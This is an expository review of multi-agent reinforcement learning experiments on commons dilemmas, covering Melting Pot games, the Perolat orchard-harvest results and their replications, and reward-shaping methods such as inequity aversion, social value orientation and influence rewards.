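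Köster and colleagues call these the start-up problem and the free-rider problem, and they tested them separately in a larger version with 24 players, 685 plants and five colors. When all the agents had the same taste, planting stalled with about 58 percent of the plants in one color, though everyone would have gained from a larger share. When the agents were split evenly among four tastes, they replaced each other's plants, zapped each other more and earned less. If the field was a single color from the start, agents with different tastes left it alone, which suggests that the difficulty lies in reaching a single color.

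Players can also see some of each other's past behavior in this game, unlike in commons harvest. A player takes on the color it last planted and may turn white when it eats, so others can identify free riders and zap them. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon after removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) used this game and Clean Up to study punishment, and its version of this game has 384 plants instead of 348.

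### Territory: income from land that players can destroy

In Territory, players earn rewards by painting walls in their own color. They can touch a wall with a brush or fling paint up to two squares, far enough to claim the other side of a thick wall. The paint takes 25 steps to dry (100 in the first version of Melting Pot). After that, the wall's owner receives an average reward of 0.01 per step until another player paints over it, so a player who claims a wall at the start of a 1,000-step game and keeps it receives a little under 10 from it.

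Two hits from the zapping beam permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the game. When a player is removed, all of that player's walls become unclaimed. A selfish player is therefore tempted to eliminate a neighbor, who then cannot retaliate, and take over the land.

The group does best if players claim every wall quickly, settle on borders and avoid shooting. A wall yields the same reward whoever owns it, so taking a neighbor's walls intact hardly changes the group's average return. When a player paints over a neighbor's wall, the group loses only about 0.25 points during the 25 steps the paint takes to dry, but it loses nearly 10 when a player destroys a wall early.

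Agapiou and colleagues describe three maps. On the Open map, nine players start close together, some distance from the walls. On the Rooms map, each of the nine starts in a separate room, which suggests an obvious way to divide the land. An invader has to destroy a wall to enter another room, and it leaves its own room undefended. Its other neighbors then have a reason to invade too, so a single attack can spread into a general conflict. On the Inside Out map, five players work their way into a maze that changes from game to game, so they have to settle new borders each time.

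### Externality Mushrooms: harm without delay

An externality is an effect of someone's action on other people. In Externality Mushrooms, the color of a mushroom determines who gets the reward when a player eats it. With the five players in Melting Pot's tests, the rewards work out as follows:

| Mushroom | Eater's reward | Reward to each other player | Group total | Steps the eater is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
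| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 10 |

Eating an orange mushroom reduces the player's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom on the map with probability 0.25. A player could therefore eat orange mushrooms to remove the selfish option for everyone.

A selfish player prefers red mushrooms, while the group gains more from each green or blue one. The other players gain or miss out in the same step, so an agent doesn't have to connect an action with a distant consequence. For this reason, Agapiou and colleagues call the game a sequential social dilemma but not an intertemporal one. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting always gives an individual the highest reward over the next few steps. Read literally, that definition seems to cover the mushrooms too, since red gives the eater the most reward right away. The game differs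 in how soon an action affects the other players.

Even here, part of the harm comes later, because the mushrooms eventually run out if everyone eats only red ones. Red mushrooms can regrow after a player eats any color, but green ones regrow only after someone eats green or blue, and blue ones only after someone eats blue. The group does best by eating a mix that keeps the more valuable kinds growing. Two players who prefer green can eat enough green mushrooms to keep the map from emptying while the other three eat only red.

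### Factory of the Commons: a stock that never regrows

Three players share a factory with two kinds of machine and a limited number of blue cubes, and no new cubes arrive from outside. One machine turns a cube into an apple and a new cube. The other turns a cube into two apples and no cube, although the same description elsewhere gives its input as two cubes. Players earn rewards only by eating apples.

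Suppose a player working alone has ten cubes and time to use a machine 100 times. Using only the wasteful machine yields 20 apples and leaves the factory useless. Using only the sustainable machine yields 100. The player can handle only one cube at a time, so spare cubes are of no use, and the player can do slightly better by putting nine cubes through the wasteful machine, using the last cube 90 times in the sustainable one, and then putting it through the wasteful machine at the end. This yields 110 apples.

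A group of three should therefore keep about one cube per player in circulation and can use up the rest. But another player may waste a cube that someone was saving. Players can grapple and shove each other to protect the supply. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that a careful player among wasteful ones should use a sustainable machine out of their sight.

### Why success in one game may not carry over

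The games differ in what an agent has to learn. The table's last-column entries for Territory and Factory of the Commons are based on the games' rules rather than measured returns.

| Game | What the group can lose | Can players undo the damage? | When others feel the harm | Can one defector ruin the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons harvest (Open) | apple patches | no, once a patch is bare | later | yes, or nearly |
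| Clean Up | clean water, and so apples | yes, by cleaning | later | no, if enough others clean |
| Allelopathic Harvest | fast ripening | yes, by replanting | later | not just by refusing to plant |
| Territory | walls and players | no, once they are destroyed or removed | at once, and for the rest of the game | possibly, by setting off a wider conflict |
| Externality Mushrooms | shared rewards, and eventually mushrooms | partly, while the right kinds can still regrow | mostly at once | no, if enough others eat green |
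| Factory of the Commons | cubes | no | when the cubes run out | yes, if it can reach them all |

A single cooperator also has more influence in some games than in others. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on variants of Clean Up and commons harvest with hidden rules, such as which tools remove which waste and which apples give the most reward. In one experiment, five different models played together. In the Clean Up game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept working while two of the others almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the commons harvest game, Claude stopped sparing apples once the others kept taking them, and the orchard was bare as early as with teams of the less restrained models.

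The experiment covered only three sets of hidden rules per game, but the games' basic rules explain the difference. A player who cleans adds to the supply of apples even if nobody helps, but if a player spares an apple, another player can still eat it.

Training methods can also rank differently from one game to the next. Hughes and colleagues found that penalizing agents for earning more than others worked well in Clean Up, while penalizing them for earning less worked better in Harvest. Guo and colleagues varied how much each agent counted the others' rewards. On the Open map, groups did best when agents counted others' rewards as much as their own, with a return of 420, compared with 283 when they counted them half as much. In Clean Up, the half-weight setting returned 1,780 and equal weight returned 970.

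## What self-interested learners do to the resource

In 2017 experiments by Perolat and colleagues, agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves learned to spare a patch, strip it or fight over it. Their behaviour depended on how many agents shared the map, how long they had trained and which of them could use the beam.

Each agent had its own small neural network and shared no experience or rewards with the others. The input was an image of the agent's surroundings, 20 by 21 squares in three color channels, or 1,260 numbers. Two hidden layers of 32 units led to an output layer with one estimate for each of the eight actions. If the layers were fully connected, each network had about 42,000 adjustable weights. The share of random moves fell linearly from 100% to 10%.

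### One agent alone

Even without competition, an agent could strip an orchard because it discounts the future too heavily for regrowth to matter, or because it cannot learn which apples to spare. Perolat and colleagues therefore first trained a single agent, on a small map where even one player moving at random sometimes eats every apple.

The agent's return rose steadily, and by the end of training the agent followed a nearly optimal route and harvested sustainably. This one agent got all the regrowth, so it could always get a higher return than it would by destroying the stock.

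An agent trained with the same method and a discount factor of 0.99 can therefore learn restraint. The group played on a different map, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes heavy discounting or poor learning an unlikely explanation for the group's results.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The main experiment put twelve agents on a larger open map, designed so that one player could not eat all the apples alone but several together easily could. Training went through three phases, which the researchers call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

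Apples stayed plentiful during the first phase. The agents wandered and ate whatever apples they stepped on, which left so many uneaten that the group's harvest was already close to its eventual peak. Over several hundred episodes, they learned to head for the densest patches of apples and to stop firing the beam, because they found no benefit in it.

One of the eight actions is a shot, so twelve players choosing actions at random would fire about 1,500 times in 1,000 steps if none were timed out. Time-outs from these random shots may have protected some of the stock in the earliest episodes.

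The second phase began around episode 900. By then each agent was good at finding apples, and together they ate them faster than the orchard could regrow them. In a recording made after 1,100 episodes, the last apple was gone by about step 500, so no more could grow until the game reset. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when moving at random.

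The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, an agent that zapped a rival could eat the apples the rival would have taken, so firing the beam now increased its reward. The agents later also zapped each other when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until both were slightly above their original levels. In a recording made after 3,900 episodes, the apples lasted the whole episode.

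The recovery happened because players who are out of the game can't eat. Each hit removed a player for 25 steps, so keeping four of the twelve out at any time would take 160 hits in 1,000 steps, or about one every six steps, and would reduce the pressure on the orchard. Each agent gained from a shot because it removed a competitor for nearby apples, and the benefit to the orchard was a side effect.

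Perolat and colleagues checked this by training twelve agents on the same map without the beam, which left them no way to remove competitors. The group did not learn to hold back. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often ate everything before the episode ended.

### Why everyone learns to zap

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is used to analyze situations in which many people choose between two options and each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. Here the options are a policy that zaps with the beam and one that never zaps. The horizontal axis shows the number of players who never zap, and three curves show the average return for a player who zaps, a player who doesn't, and the whole group.

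If zapping gives a player a higher return no matter how many others zap, it is the dominant choice, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to zap. The group's curve peaks at the mix of zappers and non-zappers that is best for the group, which may differ from the equilibrium.

With only two players, the diagram reduces to four numbers. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports them for a two-agent version of the game, in which the beam stuns its target and each step reduces an agent's reward by 0.01. An agent could stun the other and harvest freely, or never stun and sometimes wait for apples to regrow.

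| What the other agent does | Reward per step for stunning and harvesting freely | Reward per step for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stuns and harvests freely | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Shows restraint | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Stunning gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other agent does, so two self-interested agents end up with 0.06 each when they could have had 0.3 each. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma because both greed and fear favor defection.

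However, the payoffs don't meet one of the conditions for a social dilemma given earlier, that two cooperators together earn more than a defector and its victim. Two restrained agents together collect 0.6, while a defector and its victim collect 0.89. The pair's total harvest is therefore highest when one agent keeps the other out of action and harvests alone.

Perolat and colleagues found something similar with twelve players. After 3,000 episodes of training, zapping gave a higher return than not zapping, whatever the number of non-zappers. All twelve players therefore zap at equilibrium, but the average return was highest with seven non-zappers and five zappers. Presumably, five zappers removed enough harvesters to protect the stock, and with more zappers the group lost more time to shooting and time-outs. The group can't stay at this mix because each of the seven non-zappers would get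 a higher return by starting to zap.

The incentives looked different early in training. After 500 episodes, each additional non-zapper lowered the returns of both zappers and non-zappers, so one player's zapping helped everyone else, probably by reducing the number of harvesters.

By episode 3,000 this was no longer always true. Once more than five players were non-zappers, another player giving up the beam raised the remaining zappers' returns and lowered the other non-zappers' returns. The zappers probably gained because one fewer rival was shooting at them, while the non-zappers faced more competition for the apples that the zappers did not control.

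The conclusion also depends on which two policies the diagram compares. When Guo and colleagues compared restrained harvesters with selfish ones, selfish harvesting was not dominant. They also noticed that their restrained agents tended to hold back even more when a selfish agent was present. The restrained agents had learned to leave many apples in each patch, and they kept waiting for regrowth while the selfish agent ate the apples they had left.

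### Territory and inequality

An agent that could keep all others out of part of the map would have the same incentives there as the lone agent. In the 13-site patch described earlier, with the 2017 regrowth rates, leaving five apples unpicked is worth 24 apples to a sole user but only 2 to each of twelve agents sharing the patch, while picking them yields 5 immediately.

To test whether an agent would learn to claim land, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. They repeated the training several times from different random starting points. The armed agent learned to control a territory, in one example the lower left corner of the map, and to zap agents that entered it. It moved over a smaller area than the others and collected more apples. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents depleted most of the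 rest of the map.

The experiment therefore produced both outcomes at once. The learning method, discount factor and regrowth rule were the same in both parts of the map, but the agents differed in whether they could keep competitors out.

The researchers then gave all twelve agents the beam again and trained them on the four maps described earlier. The maps differ in their interior walls, and one has a region where apples regrow faster. Returns were more unequal on the maps with single entrances, where the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the harvest for a long time.

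Since the equality measure can't distinguish one permanent winner from a group that takes turns, Perolat and colleagues identified the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. Its lead lasted on the map with one richer region but eventually disappeared on the map with four equal regions. It also had no lasting advantage on the maps with more entrances or no interior walls.

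A likely explanation is that, when the regions are equal, latecomers can learn to defend one just as good. If one region is better than the others, an agent that already holds it has an advantage the rest can't match elsewhere.

An early lead can disappear without everyone ending up with an equal share. With twelve agents and four regions, some agents must share a region or go without one. If four agents each held one region and took a quarter of the harvest, equality would be only 4/12, or about 0.33.

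Perolat and colleagues compare these territories with those in real fisheries, citing studies of lobster fishing in Maine and Northumberland and of a fishing community in Newfoundland. They also mention the laboratory study *TURFS in the lab*, described earlier, in which people playing a similar game divided up the space. The people and the agents both limited access to parts of the resource and then managed those parts better. But the people agreed on their division by talking, while the armed agent took its territory by force, and the other eleven agents had no say in the boundaries and got none of the resource inside them.

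### Whether this solves the dilemma

Perolat and colleagues write that the agents "solved" (their quotation marks) the tragedy of the commons by reducing the number of active players to a level the orchard could support. The agents kept the resource alive even though nobody had programmed them to claim land or thin out the harvesters, and they could not bargain, appeal to an authority or reason about each other's thoughts. The researchers conclude that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to manage a commons, and they point out that nonhuman organisms also manage shared resources.

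Economic theory offers some support for this view. Turning a shared resource into private property is a standard remedy for overuse, and the armed agent did look after the land it controlled. Well-managed commons often limit access too, such as the long-lived systems Ostrom studied, which had clear boundaries.

Wu and Silva (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Gossip Agents*, arguing that the orchard survived because agents excluded competitors, not because they voluntarily held back. The experiment without the beam supports this reading of the main result, since mature agents that had learned to spare apples for the group's sake should have been able to do so without shooting.

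Some later descriptions make the recovery on the open map sound more cooperative than the evidence suggests. For example, in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) say that mature agents harvest more sustainably, balancing immediate reward with preserving the commons. That description better fits an agent guarding its own territory.

The agents stopped depleting the resource, but the social dilemma remained. In the Schelling diagram from late in training, each player still did better by zapping, although the group would have done better with fewer zappers. The final harvest was also only slightly larger than what the group had collected when moving at random, so most of the recovery made up for losses that learning had caused. The outcome also depends on the beam removing players for long enough to reduce the number harvesting. In the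 Melting Pot port, a hit player returns after 4 steps, so seven players would need about 580 hits in 1,000 steps to keep a third of the group out.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 reproduce the collapse much more reliably than the recovery. Several used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions directly and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Standard PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done and then discards the data, whereas a deep Q-network stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly.

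Caftory and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-networks and with PPO, using the ordinary reward of 1 per apple. With deep Q-networks, they reproduced the collapse and the later recovery, though they show only a single run. With PPO, the agents always ended up overharvesting and never recovered, even with different training settings and longer training.

The researchers suggest that PPO's lack of memory may be responsible. Once all the agents are greedy, PPO sees only data from a depleted orchard, while a deep Q-network can still learn from earlier episodes when apples were plentiful. The researchers cite evidence that adding a memory helps PPO in other tasks with rare rewards, but they did not test this in commons harvest.

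A simpler reason may be that the deep Q-networks in the 2017 experiments never stopped making random moves. Twelve agents that each move at random a tenth of the time fire about 150 random shots per 1,000 steps. Those shots gave the agents repeated chances to learn that zapping benefits them when apples are scarce. Caftory and colleagues reduced the incentive for random behavior as PPO training went on, so their agents may have had fewer such chances later.

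Wu and Silva's results suggest that using a deep Q-network is not enough to produce a recovery either. They trained ten independent deep Q-learning agents, which could use a time-out beam, and repeated the training ten times. The average return per agent peaked at about 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50. The average time at which agents collected apples fell from about step 480 to about step 260, so they were collecting most of their apples in the first half of the episode. Neither measure recovered, although training lasted more than 5,000 episodes, well past the point at which the 2017 agents had begun to recover.

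Wu and Silva's agents had discovered the beam, since they spent more time in time-outs than agents in the same study that could damage their reputations by shooting. Their harvest also declined less than in 2017, by about a quarter instead of more than half. They saw only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents saw twenty squares ahead. A shorter view could make it harder to guard an area, but the researchers did not test this.

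Guo and colleagues' results cover seven agents that learned with PPO on versions of the three Melting Pot maps. Agents trained on their own rewards did almost equally badly on all of them:

| Map | Group return, own rewards | Apples left, own rewards | Group return, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 0.9 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 1.7 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 1.4 | 342 |

The self-interested groups collected 16 to 21 percent as much as groups trained on everyone's combined reward. The results were essentially the same whether the seven agents shared one network or each had its own, so the collapse did not occur just because all the agents behaved alike.

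The walls made little difference here, although Perolat and colleagues had found that walls helped agents claim territory. The Closed map has two rooms, each of which a single agent could guard. If agents had learned to guard these rooms and harvest carefully, more than one or two apples should have been left.

The experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. Compared with the 2017 experiment, Guo and colleagues used a different learning method, fewer agents, a smaller view and much slower regrowth in nearly bare patches. Caftory and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they changed the learning method and kept the game the same, but one successful run is weak evidence. The collapse has appeared with both learning methods and in several versions of the game, but whether agents then return to a sustainable harvest seems to depend on details that nobody has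 yet varied one at a time.

### Evolution in a world that never resets

In all of these experiments, the environment resets at the start of each episode, which restores a ruined orchard. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) removed the resets and replaced learning from rewards with neuroevolution, in which agents that survive pass on their neural networks with random mutations.

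The simulation started with 330 agents on a grid of 400 by 200 squares, allowed up to 1,000, and ran for a million steps. Agents had no beam. Each lost 0.025 units of energy per step and gained 1 from eating, so one meal lasted 40 steps. An agent that kept its energy high enough for 140 steps produced a mutated copy of itself on the same square. Agents died after going without energy for 200 steps or when they grew too old.

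The population collapsed in three of five runs. In one of the surviving runs, food was abundant at first, and the most successful agents traveled quickly and ate what they found. The population then grew until it had nearly wiped out the food. After about 200,000 steps, more agents began to stay in one place and wait for food to spread around them. The two types then coexisted, and the numbers of agents and food items rose and fell in cycles.

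Hamon and colleagues tested 50 agents from the end of the run, one at a time, in small areas with different amounts of food. They measured greed as the share of 20-step periods with food in view in which the agent ate. Nine of the 50 were significantly less greedy when food was abundant than when it was scarce. These agents stayed near a rich patch and ate from it slowly, but in a poor area they ate what there was and left.

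This is closer to restraint than anything in the main 2017 experiment, since the agents held back with no other agent present to force them. But the rules also made restraint easier. Energy was capped at 3 units, so a full agent gained nothing by eating more, while in commons harvest every apple is worth another point. Food also appeared occasionally on bare ground, so a stripped area could recover. And because offspring started beside their parents, food that an agent spared could feed its descendants. The researchers suggest studying this last explanation in future work.

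Starvation also had some of the effect that the beam had in 2017, because it reduced the number of agents when food ran short. The agents' remaining restraint depended on the presence of other agents. When the researchers allowed agents to reproduce during the tests in food-rich areas, newcomers appeared after 20 steps and average consumption rose significantly. The group then slowed down again, and its members spread out and stayed near food without eating it.

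## Changing the rewards agents learn from

Self-interested learners tend to strip the orchard because their only reward comes from the apples they eat themselves. Researchers can leave the game as it is and change what the agent learns from, usually by adding a term:

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward from the game and *F*ᵢ is a term that usually depends on the other agents. The returns below count only apples and fines, so an agent can't raise its score through *F*ᵢ alone.

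The methods differ in what an agent must know about other agents. The earliest methods require every agent's reward at every step. Later ones use only the other agents' actions, a ranking of whole episodes, or an estimate the agent makes from its own experience.

### Sharing the group's reward

The simplest extra term is the reward of the other agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way as a comparison for their own method. Each agent learned from

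*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *η* Σⱼ *r*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. With *η* = 0 the agent is selfish, and with *η* = 1 it learns from the group's total.

The 13-site patch described earlier shows why this can work. With Melting Pot's numbers, sparing five apples was worth about 12 to the group but only 1.7 to each of seven players. An agent that shares rewards values it at 1.7 + 10.3*η*, compared with 5 for eating the apples itself, so it has a reason to hold back if *η* exceeds about 0.32 and the others hold back too.

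Jaques and colleagues used five agents in Harvest and Clean Up and tried weights from 0 to 2. The best weight was 0.85 in both games. Collective return was higher than with selfish learners, but it was divided very unequally among the agents. In Clean Up, whenever a group scored above 20, at least one agent had a zero or negative return.

Sharing rewards makes it harder to work out which actions led to which rewards, a problem called credit assignment. In a group of seven that shares everything equally, about six of every seven rewards come from apples that another agent ate, often out of view. These rewards add noise to the agent's learning signal, and larger groups add more. Sharing also leads to the lazy agent problem. An agent that stands still while the others harvest keeps receiving reward, so training may reinforce standing still.

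In commons harvest, a lazy agent can even improve the group's score. Jaques and colleagues found that collective return in Harvest was very high when one agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer agent was harvesting. They discarded such runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done.

In the seven-agent experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, agents that learned from rewards that included the average of the others' recent rewards reached a collective return of 657, compared with 211 for ordinary learners. However, a single agent received about 560 of the 657.

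### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of inequity aversion that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It subtracts a penalty when an agent earns less than others, which the researchers loosely call envy, and another when it earns more, which they call guilt:

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*α*/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − (*β*/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0)

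The weight *α* controls envy and *β* controls guilt. The comparison uses smoothed rewards *e*, because two agents with equal harvests rarely eat an apple in the same step. Each smoothed reward follows

*e*ⱼ(*t*) = *γλ* *e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*)

so an apple counts fully when an agent eats it and then gradually fades. *γ* is the discount factor, and *λ* adjusts how fast the memory fades. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed reward.

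The strongest results came from *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 9 and the other four have 1 each. The envy term subtracts 5/4 × 8 = 10 points per step from each of the four, while the guilt term subtracts only 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4 from the leader.

In Harvest, envy gives an agent a reason to use the beam, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. If one of the four hits the leader, the leader's smoothed reward falls to −41 and the shooter's to 0, which reduces the shooter's envy penalty from 10 to 3.75 per step. Agents that eat fast therefore get fined soon afterward, and they learn to slow down long before they could have learned it from the orchard's collapse.

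One agent with the envy term was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. Guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Whether an agent's restraint narrows the gap in rewards depends on how the apples are arranged, which changes quickly, so guilt gives the agent a noisy signal about which apples to leave.

In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can narrow the gap by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. In groups with the guilt term, two of the five agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. Envy did not help there, since a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra term, the benefit disappeared in both games, which supports their view that the term works as an early warning of distant harm.

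Guilt puts the work on the cleaners, while envy causes both the fined agents and the shooters to lose reward. Envy can lead to constant fighting as well as an orderly harvest. The policing worked less well in the larger game that Mohamed and colleagues used, where inequity-averse agents that could see everyone's true rewards nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Their average return of −1,935 had a 95 percent interval of about 4,600 on either side, so the outcome varied widely from run to run.

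### Aiming for a ratio

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide rewards between self and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the division as an angle:

*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns the same as the others on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward for missing it:

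*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *w* |*θ*ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ − *θ*|

The researchers used HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with completely separate patches, and set *w* to 0.2. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In uniform populations every agent had the same target, while in mixed ones the targets varied around an average.

| Population | Average target | Collective return | Equality |
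|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Judging by the paper's median returns, these totals cover all 30 agents, so agents with a target of 0° would have collected about 20 apples each per episode.

Giving every agent a target angle of 45° helped little, probably because the angle doesn't measure how much there is to share. For example, five agents that strip the orchard at the same pace each have an angle of exactly 45°.

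The uniform 90° populations collected the most apples. Each agent aimed to earn nothing while the others earned everything, a goal they could not all reach at once. In practice, most agents held back and earned little, while a few ate the apples. Collective return does not show this inequality because it only adds up the agents' rewards.

Mixed populations had a higher median return than uniform ones (27.8 compared with 15.8). McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps agents avoid this extreme split. However, they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations' good result there may come from the high average target rather than the mixing. At 45°, where the two can be compared directly, the mixed populations led by 98 points, which was well within the variation between populations.

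The evidence that the targets change behavior is clearer. In 100 episodes with one mixed population, agents with higher targets left the last apple in a patch more often. They also stayed farther from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches.

A later version drops the target and simply weights the two rewards. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used

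*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ cos *θ* + *r̄* sin *θ*

where *r̄* is the average reward of the others. At 45°, an agent now gains ten times as much when everyone earns ten times as much. This removes the weakness of the ratio, but it brings back the credit-assignment problem of shared rewards.

### Rewarding influence on others

An agent usually can't see what others earn, but it may see what they do. The main method of Jaques and colleagues rewards an agent when its action changes what another agent is likely to do next. For agent *k* the added term is a weight times

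*c*ₖ = Σⱼ *D*[*p*(*a*ⱼ | *a*ₖ, *s*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *s*ⱼ)]

The first probability is agent *j*'s chance of each action given what *k* actually did. The second averages over everything *k* could have done. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If *j* can only turn left or right, and turns left with probability 0.5 on average but 0.9 after *k*'s actual move, then *D* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. *D* is zero if *k*'s move doesn't change *j*'s probabilities.

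In the first experiment, the program read these probabilities directly from the other agents' networks. In another experiment, each agent learned to predict the other agents' actions from their past actions, and received the influence reward only for agents it could see. This version requires no access to other agents' rewards or networks.

In Harvest with five agents, groups with the influence reward finished above the previous best score of 750 points, which came from inequity aversion. Ordinary learners barely improved. The influence groups also stayed ahead when the researchers multiplied collective return by equality, so their lead did not come from one agent taking everything.

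In one Clean Up recording, the influencing agent moved only when going after an apple, so its movement signaled to the others that there were apples outside their view. The researchers saw a similar pattern in Harvest. But knowing where apples are does not stop an agent from eating the last one. The researchers inferred cooperation from the higher return without isolating what kept the orchard from being depleted.

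Jaques and colleagues point out that an agent can also influence others by harming them, but in their tests influence mostly helped. When one agent could free another from a box, agents with the influence reward did so in 88 percent of episodes, while ordinary learners never did. In a version with messages, the agents that others influenced most also tended to earn more reward, though the correlation in Harvest was modest at 0.34. The paper doesn't identify a group of agents that was left worse off.

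### Learning the reward from ranked episodes

All of these terms are formulas that a researcher wrote by hand. A learned incentive instead starts from a ranking of whole episodes, which a program uses to assign reward to individual steps. The agents don't need to know anything about each other's rewards, but whoever ranks the episodes must see how the whole group fared.

Caftory and colleagues trained a network that assigns a reward *r̂*(*o*, *a*) to each observation and action. They rank pairs of episodes by a measure such as efficiency, add up the predicted rewards in each episode to get *s*₁ and *s*₂, and adjust the network so that

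*P*(episode 1 ranks higher) = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂))

matches the actual ranking. With sums of 12 and 10, the network gives the first episode an 88 percent chance of ranking higher. The agents then learn from the predicted rewards instead of the game's rewards.

Five agents trained this way in Harvest, with a time-out beam, recovered from the collapse, while ordinary PPO agents never did. In one version, which compared all the agents' experience together, the network learned on its own to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbors. The other version, which compared agents one at a time, showed no such difference. Its agents also recovered, so spotting isolated apples can't be the whole explanation.

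When the ranking used only efficiency, equality steadily declined in the version that compared single agents. Ranking by efficiency times equality kept shares more even, though the groups initially overharvested more. Caftory and colleagues tested only one game, with error-free rankings, and people judging real groups would be less consistent.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ranked episodes by resilience, meaning how well a group withstands and recovers from a disruption such as a sudden loss of apples. Their score combines the agents' consumption, the remaining apples, inequality and the time agents wait between meals. It uses a harmonic mean, which a single bad value pulls down sharply. They ranked 500 episodes of random play and fitted a reward of the form

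*R̂*(*s*) = *w* · *φ*(*s*) + *b*

where *φ*(*s*) lists features of the state, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance to the nearest one. The fitting adjusts the weights *w* so that more resilient episodes add up to more reward. The agents learned from a combination of this shared reward and their own apples. Some versions of the learned reward made agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few of them.

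On the small grid with two agents, the combined reward led to complete collapse in 13.2 percent of 500 test episodes, far less often than ordinary PPO did. On the larger grid with four agents, the last apple disappeared in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for PPO. Average consumption rose from 16.7 to 22.9 apples. The resilience score rose from 0.81 to 0.89, but the difference was not statistically significant.

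The best version of the learned reward used features that the researchers chose by hand. On the small grid, one agent roamed while the other stayed and harvested near the right edge. The published averages don't show whether the two harvested equal amounts.

### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

A person who sees someone eat an apple can guess what it is worth to them. Mohamed and colleagues applied this idea to learning agents. Agent *i* learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next, then applies the same predictor to agent *j*:

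*r̂*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ(*o*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ, *o*′ⱼ)

The estimate can replace the true reward in any of the formulas above, such as inequity aversion. It can also go directly into the policy update. An actor-critic method such as PPO strengthens an action according to a score *q*, which measures how much better things went than expected. The second approach replaces the agent's own score with

*q*ᵢᵢ + *α* × (average of *q*ᵢⱼ over the other agents)

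where *q*ᵢⱼ measures how much better things went for agent *j*, judged by agent *i*'s predictions. If an agent strips a patch, the others' prospects worsen, their scores turn negative and the action loses credit.

The table shows results for seven agents with a full view of the map, averaged over eight training runs.

| What agents learned from | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return | Average step of eating |
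|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 46 |
| Own and others' true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 26.5 | 3.2 | 349 |
| Others' estimated rewards, in the policy update | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards | 271 | 15.2 | 0.3 | 77 |
| Own rewards, rescaled | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 108 |

Using estimates in the policy update roughly doubled the group's harvest compared with ordinary learners, but the poorest agent's return fell from 27.9 to 8.5.

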